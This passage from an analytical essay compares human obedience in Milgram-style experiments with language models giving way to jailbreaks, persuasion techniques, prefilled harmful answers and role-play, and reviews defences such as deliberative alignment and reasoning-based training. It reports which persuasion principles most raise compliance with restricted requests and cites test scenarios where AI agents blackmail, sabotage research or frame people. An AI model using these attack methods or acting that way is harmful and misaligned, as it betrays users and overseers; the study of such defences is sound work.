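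The same test would be more informative during an attack. If the signal still followed the reasons while the model wrote the letter, that would be evidence that some of the model's analytical competence had survived the jailbreak, though its practical competence would remain in doubt.

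## How people give way under pressure, and what the comparison shows

The two sides disagree about how often a morally competent agent would give way under pressure. People are the only agents that almost everyone considers morally competent, so the obvious evidence to look at is how often they give way.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963) describes an experiment on 40 men who thought they were taking part in a study of memory at Yale. Each man had to test a "learner" in the next room, who was secretly working for Milgram, and punish every wrong answer with an electric shock. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose in steps of 15 to a maximum of 450. They were fake, but nearly all the men believed they were real, and on average the men rated the pain of the last few at 13.4 on a 14-point scale. At 300 volts the learner pounded on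 the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent.

When a man hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". All 40 men gave the 300-volt shock, and 26 (65%) went on to 450 volts. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would continue to 450 volts. Their average guess was 1.2, and nobody guessed more than 3.

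Ethical and legal limits now prevent American researchers from repeating the full experiment. Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) therefore stopped each session at 150 volts, when the learner first protests aloud. In Milgram's run of this version, 79% of those who continued past the protest went to the end. Burger tested 70 adults. In the condition closest to Milgram's, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the original. If 79% of them had gone to the end, about 55% of participants in that condition would have obeyed fully. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, a 2015 replication by Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found more obedience than Milgram did, though with weaker shocks.

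Milgram's famous 65% obedience rate comes from one version of his experiment. He ran about 30 variants, and *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) points out that the share of participants who went to 450 volts ranged from none to nearly all. Across all the variants, most participants stopped before the end. So competent people don't give way at a single rate, and the 65% can't serve as a benchmark for a model facing a different kind of pressure.

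### Why few people call the participants incompetent

The men in the 1963 experiment knew something was wrong. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of them laughed nervously, and participants later explained that they hadn't enjoyed hurting anyone. They held ordinary jobs as clerks, teachers and engineers, and nothing suggests they judged badly in the rest of their lives. The moral question was easy, since students who only heard about the set-up expected almost everyone to stop.

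These signs are good evidence of what Lazar calls analytical competence, but weaker evidence of practical competence. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris have used experiments like Milgram's to argue that people lack the stable character traits we usually attribute to them. On that view, the 26 obedient men understood the situation well enough, but their disposition to act on that understanding was weaker than people had supposed.

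Haslam and Reicher describe the participants as torn between the experimenter and the learner, and reject the usual view that people obey authority blindly. Participants tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said they had no choice. Haslam and Reicher infer that people obeyed because they identified with the scientific project and believed it was important. They call this engaged followership. If they are right, the men gave way because they put far too much weight on what they took to be a good reason. That is close to Millière's diagnosis of language models, yet nobody concludes that the men were unable to weigh one norm against another.

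The evidence for this reading is mixed. The experimenter gave his replies in a fixed order, so only people who had already resisted three times heard the final command, and they might have refused whatever he said next. Milgram also never measured how strongly participants identified with science. Later researchers asked observers to estimate this from descriptions of each variant. The observers' estimates matched the levels of obedience well, but *Shock Treatment*, a digital restaging of the experiments, acknowledges the limits of such after-the-fact evidence. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea directly with an online analogue of Milgram's task. In two studies, people completed more trials when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study didn't reproduce the effect.

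### Which of these signs a model could show

A model can write that it is uncomfortable with deceiving an elderly woman, and then write the nephew's letter anyway. Milgram's participants had to defy a stern man in a lab coat when they objected. A model gives up nothing by writing the same words, which are common in its training text. Its protest is more than learned text only if its conduct changes too. Researchers could check whether models that object to a request are more likely to stop partway or leave out the harmful part.

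The comparison between people and models is weaker for distress. The men in Milgram's obedience experiments sweated and trembled, which is hard to fake, and they had no reason to fake it. A model has no hands, so when it writes that its hands are shaking, it is only producing text. The closest equivalent is a harm signal inside the model that stays strong while it complies. That signal is evidence that the model recognizes the harm, not that it feels anguish.

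Good judgment elsewhere carries over best, because testing it on unfamiliar cases doesn't require the model to feel anything.

Another sign is what someone does to help the victim while giving way. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* found that participants' stress and how much they helped the learner were both related to identification with science, though in more complicated ways than the researchers had expected. A model might write the letter but have the nephew offer to show his aunt the dentist's bill, giving her a chance to discover the lie. That would be harder to dismiss as mere words, although few developers would want a model that secretly sabotages its work.

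A model can also appear to give way under pressure because it is repeating text it was trained on. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave GPT models the personas of Milgram's participants, and the models reproduced the human pattern of escalating shocks. But accounts of Milgram's work are common in training text, so the models may have been repeating them.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three models a text version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. Asch's participants heard a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of them went along with it. When the prompt didn't mention the experiment, all three models ignored the group almost every time. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of the standard trials, while the two Llama models still almost never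 did. The OpenAI model stated the right answer before giving the group's.

The name may have worked as an instruction, since it revealed that the study was about conformity. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate under the named condition fell to 39.2%, so familiarity with the original task seems to have mattered too. A model that gives way in a famous experiment may therefore be playing the part of a participant, in which case the result is weak evidence of how it responds to pressure in a situation it doesn't recognise.

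### Classic persuasion used on models

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion techniques directly instead of using famous experiments. They took seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. The model complied 33.3% of the time without persuasion and 72.0% of the time with it.

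The insult is a poor test of moral competence because calling someone a jerk at their request does little harm. A model may refuse out of habit, and it may comply without making a moral mistake. The researchers now describe the study as preliminary.

Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), dropped the insult request and tested only requests about regulated drugs. It covered 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the averages for the three models.

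| Principle | Without persuasion | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Compliance without persuasion (the middle column) also varied, from 19% to 57% depending on the wording and setting, even though the same models received requests for the same six substances. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

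Commitment had the largest effect, but its control was also the least similar to the persuasive version. The persuasive version included an earlier exchange in which the model complied with an easier request, and the control didn't. The model may therefore have given way because it tends to continue the pattern of a conversation, rather than because of social pressure. If commitment is left out, the average increase falls from 16 points to about 12.

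The researchers also chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This made changes easier to detect, but the study therefore measured the effect of persuasion only on borderline requests. It can't show how often persuasion would overturn an otherwise firm refusal.

The increase was much smaller than the 39 points in the earlier study, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that newer models seem harder to sway. They may be, but the follow-up also used different requests, and its three models are all small and well behind the current frontier.

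Meincke and colleagues call the models' susceptibility "parahuman". They suggest that models learned it from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and from human raters who rewarded polite, cooperative answers. The explanation is reasonable, but neither study put the same requests to people. The studies therefore show that techniques known to work on people also work on models, but not whether people would have complied more or less often than the models. In some traces the model remarked that the user was trying to flatter it. The researchers say people are less susceptible to a tactic when they are aware of it, but they don't report whether the model complied less often in those traces.

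### Whether deliberation protects people

Millière argues that people resist manipulation far better than models do because they can stop and deliberate. His main evidence comes from psychology and from research on social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving up information or access. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive responses from slower reflection that can overrule them. Social engineers try to prevent this reflection by creating urgency, provoking fear or guilt, and exploiting respect for authority and the wish to return a favour. Their attacks work better on people who are stressed, overworked or inattentive. Someone with time to think can ask what would happen if she refused, or whether there is a safer way to help.

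This research supports the claim that deliberation helps people, but not the comparison with models, because Millière cites no study in which people and models faced the same attack. He says that highly trained officials are "remarkably resilient" to social engineering, but doesn't say how often they fall for it. He also finds it hard to imagine people falling for typical jailbreaks. Milgram's students found it hard to imagine people giving a 450-volt shock, and they underestimated the share who would by more than 60 percentage points.

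Jailbreaks are also an unfair test for people, because the ones in circulation have survived by working on models. Scam calls that open with a crying grandchild have likewise survived because they work on grandparents. The jailbreaks would probably work poorly on grandparents, and so would the scam calls on models.

Millière concedes that time pressure, mental load and emotional distress can make deliberation fail. This makes his claim more accurate but harder to test, because he can attribute any human failure to one of these causes. Milgram's participants were certainly distressed, but much of their distress seems to have come from noticing the conflict between the experimenter's demands and the learner's suffering. Many argued about it and then continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, thinking about the value of the research even helped them continue. Deliberation protects people only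 if they reach the right conclusion and act on it, and the same is true of a model that reasons about harm before complying.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same job. Suppose researchers hire people who write letters for the public, and give them and a model the same rule, to be helpful but not to take part in deceiving anyone. A skilled persuader plays the nephew and adapts his approach to each of them. The people and the model get the same time to think and the same right to consult a colleague, and the persuader gets the same number of attempts with each. In a control condition, he asks for the letter without any persuasion. The researchers count the letters that get written and ignore what anyone says about the lie.

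Such a study would be difficult to run. The letter writers have to believe that the aunt is real, which raises ethical problems, and the model must not suspect a test. Post-training also gives models a lot of practice at refusing, so bank staff with fraud training might be a better match for them than members of the public.

### Whether models shift where people do

Even if people and models gave way equally often, they might give way to different pressures. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared what changes the moral judgments of people and models. Their dilemmas offered a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it, for example by getting an illegal medicine for a sick stranger. They then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly or made the stranger a relative. They tested 22 models, and surveyed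 132 people on 20 of the cases. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the rate of choosing to break the rule.

| | Benefits spelled out | Vivid suffering | Stranger becomes relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

People and models all became more willing to break the rule, but people responded most to relationships, while the majority of models responded most to explicit benefits. Some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion and relationships. When a dilemma about medically assisted death described a patient's agony, people shifted and most models didn't, probably because of their safety training. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the choice of some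 GPT and Claude models.

The human ranking is uncertain because it rests on only 20 cases, and the margins of error for the three human figures overlap almost entirely. The models' figures come from 108 cases. Sauter and Schirmer also told people to answer by intuition, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over a calculation of benefits. The models answered without reasoning first, though allowing them to reason made little difference.

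Comparing individual cases gives a firmer result. If models had picked up human moral psychology, their judgments should have shifted most in the same cases where people's did. For most models the match was weak, and for GPT-5.1 it was close to zero. The changes to the cases also altered facts that may be morally relevant, so the study concerns sensitivity to context rather than giving way under pressure. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people's weak points are a reliable guide to a model's.

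### Resetting and copying

Milgram's 65% is a share of people, each tested once, while the 51.3% in the persuasion study is a share of conversations with three models, each of which answered thousands of times. If half of a group of people give way, some members of the group may be steadfast and others easily led, so an employer could try to hire the steadfast ones. An employer can't do that with a single model that gives way in half of its conversations, because every conversation is with the same model.

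A person also remembers earlier attempts. If the nephew asked a human letter writer for help, was refused and came back an hour later with a different story, she would recognise him and probably trust him less, though he could still wear her down by persisting. With a model that keeps no memory between conversations, he can start afresh as often as he likes and change one detail each time. Even a low failure rate therefore offers little protection against a patient attacker.

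Running many copies of one model adds a different risk, that they all fail together. Suppose a new trick works on 1% of bank clerks, and there is also a 1% chance that it works reliably on a particular model. A bank with 1,000 clerks should expect the trick to fool about ten of them. A bank that runs 1,000 copies of the model will probably see no failures, but there is a 1% chance that every copy fails. The average number of failures is the same, but the clerks' mistakes are scattered, and a colleague may notice one in time. If all the copies share a weakness, having one copy check another's work may not help.

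The same features make models easier to repair and to study. A developer can correct every copy with one update, whereas a bank has to train its clerks one by one. Milgram couldn't find out whether a particular man would have stopped without the experimenter's appeal to the needs of science, because the man had already heard it. With a model, researchers can return to the moment before it gave way, delete a similar appeal and run the conversation again.

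## Can reasoning or further training restore the lost behaviour?

If pressure blocks a competence that a model still has, a small intervention should restore good behaviour. Time to think, a reminder or a little extra training might be enough, even if it teaches the model nothing new about right and wrong. The improvement should also extend to kinds of pressure that the intervention did not address. If the model lacks the competence, the gains should stay close to what the researchers taught it.

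A man who spoke Welsh as a child and has forgotten it may be able to hold a conversation again after a few weeks of lessons. Beginners take years, so the lessons probably revived something he already had. The same inference is less reliable for models, because nobody knows how much training a model that never had the competence would need. A few hundred examples may be enough either to revive a competence or to create one. Failure to restore the behaviour isn't decisive either, since the researchers may have picked the wrong intervention.

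A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so researchers need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal) as well as how well it resists attacks.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a point Millière relies on. They made two base models begin their replies to harmful requests with an apology and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B.

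A simpler explanation for this large apparent restoration is that text which starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary writing. The result mainly shows that a model needs little competence to look safe on such a test.

Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued it 42% to 57% of the time. They then trained the model on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. This reduced harmful continuations to between 3% and 5%.

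The training also helped against attacks that weren't in the examples. On one set of requests, the success rate of attacks using optimised strings of characters fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The rate for attacks that only varied the model's sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Latent competence would explain why the benefit extended to these attacks. But all three attacks work by getting the model past its opening refusal, so a repair at that point should help against all of them whether or not the model understands harm.

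Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplying 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B. The middle column averages four sets of harmful requests, and the last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

| Intervention | Stops the harmful answer | Refuses or flags harmless questions |
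|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Training on recovery examples | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 97.0% | 20.6% |
| Repeating the marker that opens the model's turn | 87.2% | 6.2% |
| Reading that marker with a probe | 99.9% | 0.4% |

(The over-refusal figures aren't strictly comparable. The last three count what a separate check flagged, and it is unclear whether the figure for recovery training is a total or an increase over the untrained model.)

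Recovery training, Qi and colleagues' method, helped much less here than it had with short openings. Fifty steps of further training on ordinary instructions also cut the recovery-trained model's refusals after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Because the gain shrank as the openings became less like the training examples, and mostly disappeared after unrelated training, it looks more like a habit than a recovered competence.

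Repeating the marker comes closest to purely restoring the lost behaviour, because the marker carries no information about harm and the model's parameters stay the same. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse much less often without formatting markers such as this one. Zhang and colleagues inserted it again partway through the harmful answer, let the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stopped the answer if those tokens contained a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening, but with the repeated marker it refused over 95% of the time even after 500 tokens.

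The models could evidently still recognise a harmful answer and decline to continue it. But a model trained to refuse by rote could also pass this test, because the requests were plainly harmful and it would not have to weigh anything against the harm.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but proposes a different remedy from earlier work. Its method keeps the safety decision near the start of the reply, but replaces the opening refusal with an explicit assessment of the request.

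### Teaching models to reason about rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues, presents a more ambitious remedy, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. The training has four steps:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts together with the relevant safety rules. The model writes out reasoning that refers to the rules, then an answer, and a judging model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
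3. They delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them.
4. The model practises by reinforcement learning, with the judging model scoring its answers against the rules.

The resulting model, o1, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o but refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest, so a general increase in refusals can't explain its resistance. In one example, a user hid a request for help evading the police in a simple cipher, and o1 decoded it, identified the disguise and refused.

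The comparison doesn't isolate the method, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. It also doesn't cleanly test whether the method restores lost behaviour, because the training teaches the model the rules. Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the test attacks were designed for models that didn't reason this way, so attackers would probably adapt. He thinks the method can't give a model good dispositions. It helps an already aligned model avoid mistakes, but would only help a misaligned one do the wrong thing.

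Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) made a better controlled comparison in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 on the same harmful requests. Some copies were trained on direct refusals and others on refusals that followed step-by-step reasoning. The training requests were plain, so every attack in the table was new to the models. The table shows attack success rates against the 8-billion-parameter version.

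| Attack | Refusal training | Refusal training, best of 64 answers | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Reworded request | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Wang and colleagues infer from the third column that refusal-trained models have latent knowledge about safety that they often fail to use. But taking the best of 64 answers is a very generous test. A model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 96% of cases (1 − 0.95^64). The column shows that the model can produce a safe answer, but not that it can recognise when one is needed.

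The last column is stronger evidence, because reasoning about plain requests helped against disguised ones. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the smaller model may have learned something from it. Persuasion also remained the most successful attack by a wide margin, and it is the attack most likely to bring norms into conflict. With 800 harmful requests in the training set instead of 5,000, reasoning lowered persuasion's success rate only from 84% to 72%. That is easier to explain if the extra examples taught the model something new than if they brought out what it already had.

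A smaller experiment measured the effect of each part of the training. Reasoning alone barely lowered the success rate of published jailbreaks, which was 30.0% compared with 31.5% after refusal training. Teaching the model to reflect on its reasoning and rate its safety lowered the rate to 11.0%. In one case, a model at this stage gave its reasoning the lowest safety rating but still produced the harmful answer. Training the model to base its answer on the rating lowered the rate to 4.5%. This last step trained the model to act on a judgement it had already made, which in Lazar's terms added nothing to its analytical competence.

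On another Llama model, however, two methods that work on the model's internal activity, without any written reasoning, protected against persuasion better than reasoning training did. Persuasion succeeded 32% of the time before extra training, 26% after reasoning training, and 2% and 4% after the other two methods. Wang and colleagues checked that reasoning training preserved skills such as coding and maths, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

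Even models that learn to reason about safety can be inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied deliberative alignment to small open models and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Often, when a single answer was unsafe, most of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers tended to resemble the model's behaviour before this training. Choosing the answer whose internal activity least resembled the earlier model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing at random made almost no difference.

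This suggests that the old behaviour remains alongside the new, which fits Lazar's suspicion that models fall back on earlier tendencies. However, the selection method lowered scores by about 8% on a maths test and 11% on a test of general knowledge.

### Time to think and reminders

Prompts are a purer test than training because they don't change the model's parameters. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of prompting four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Short prompts with a few worked examples made moral judgments steadier and jailbreaks less successful than elaborate multi-stage reasoning did. On simple moral questions, some of the elaborate procedures used thousands of tokens and were still less accurate.

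More reasoning therefore does not reliably help, which agrees with Kim and Flanigan's finding that step-by-step reasoning made models easier to sway. On the simple questions, there was also little lost accuracy to restore, since Claude Sonnet 4 got 94% right with or without the examples.

Wang and colleagues put a reminder, an extra guideline about roles, before each request to counter an attack that often builds fictional roles and scenarios. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 14% and from 58% to 4% for the two reasoning-trained models. For the refusal-trained models, it stayed at 96% for one and fell only from 94% to 84% for the other. If the refusal-trained models had a latent ability to see through the fiction, the reminder did little to bring it out.

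The researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks succeeded, so Millière could fairly call it a hint about what to look for. A general instruction to think about safety would be closer to a simple reminder, but it did worse in the role-play experiments by Qin and colleagues. When Qwen3-8B's reasoning started with such an instruction, harmful compliance was higher, at 33.0% compared with 25.8%. A more specific instruction to spot and refute excuses helped a Llama model, but only reduced harmful compliance from 44.3% to 35.5%.

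In the same team's comparison of eight models, newer reasoning models did not always refuse harmful requests more often than older ones that answer at once. When playing villains, Gemini 3 Flash complied with 87% of harmful requests, about as often as Qwen3-32B, while the older Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote no reasoning, complied with 57%. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons, yet it almost always refused. The ability to reason therefore doesn't protect a model by itself. What its developer trained it to reason about probably matters more, but these models differ in too many ways to be sure. A fairer test would compare a current reasoning model with its own predecessor and switch off the classifiers around both.

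### Training a model to reject its excuse

Qin and colleagues then targeted the excuse they had found in the models' traces, that staying in character requires compliance. They collected harmful answers and had GPT-4 rewrite them so that the model notices the pressure to stay in role, checks whether the harm would be real or only part of the story, and rejects consistency as a reason to comply. It then refuses in character, as a thief might refuse a job out of professional pride. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, mixed with harmless role-play.

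| Test | Harmful compliance before | After | Role fidelity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, familiar characters | 25.8% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| New characters | 7.8% | 4.4% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Role-play from another benchmark | 6.6% | 2.3% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Persuasion | 40.7% | 6.0% | | |
| Public jailbreaks | 14.2% | 4.8% | | |

Role fidelity is the average of three checks: the character's voice, the character's values, and whether the model stays in character. The training barely reduced it. A rival model, trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, complied about as rarely on the other role-play benchmark (2.7%), but its fidelity there was only 0.43 because it gave generic refusals.

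The public jailbreaks are a more independent test than persuasion of whether the training released something general, and compliance there fell by two-thirds. The drop for persuasion looks like the strongest evidence, but Qin and colleagues had taken the harmful tasks for their own scenarios from the same collection of persuasive prompts, so this pressure was partly familiar. The result for new characters is weak because, with 16 characters and five scenarios each, the fall would amount to about three answers.

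Targeting the excuse may not have been essential either. Another rival, trained on 15,000 examples of general safety reasoning, complied less often than the new model on four of the five tests. But the targeted defence needed far fewer examples and kept characters more convincing on one benchmark.

Qin and colleagues don't report how often their model refuses harmless requests. They trained it to go along with requests that are harmful only within the fiction, such as casting a spell, but role-fidelity scores don't tell us whether it learned to, because a refusal in character also scores well. If the model used a scoundrel's voice to refuse the novelist's request for a scoundrel's speech, it would look both safe and faithful to its role.

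### Training on reasons

Developers have also begun to explain their rules to models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values because OpenAI believes more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI is still exploring how to teach models why the principles matter.

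Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on whether further training can restore the lost behaviour. It used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the AI's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

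Another set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount of data. In these, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, but it took no actions and faced no temptation itself. Learning to give good advice still changed the model's own behaviour. The model trained this way also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on temptations.

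This is the pattern sought in the restoration test, where a modest amount of training has effects far from its subject. It is also surprising if a model's moral analysis and its conduct are thought to be largely separate, since practice in analysis improved conduct. But giving advice wasn't enough. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have changed the advice's firmness and tone as well as its reasons. Similarly, the model that wrote the reasoned examples had extra instructions, such as to oppose deception, so those examples may have differed from the plain ones in more than their explanations.

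Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of chat, so as an agent it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. In one of the scenarios, misconduct was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't describe the effect as releasing a blocked competence. If their diagnosis is right, the training extended Claude's good character to situations where it had previously had little influence. That is closer to Lazar's hypothesis about personas than to a complete lack of competence or a simple obstruction.

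The experiments compared reasons with demonstrations, but not with written rules like those deliberative alignment teaches. They also measured how an agent behaves when tempted, rather than how it responds to a user's jailbreak. The right response in every scenario was to hold back, so a model that had only become more timid would also score well.

A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on a set of rules and another on the same rules with the reasons for them, using equal amounts of text. The nephew and the woman who needs her passport would then approach both copies with requests unlike any in the training. If learning the reasons generalises better, the second copy should refuse the nephew more often than the first, without refusing the woman more often.
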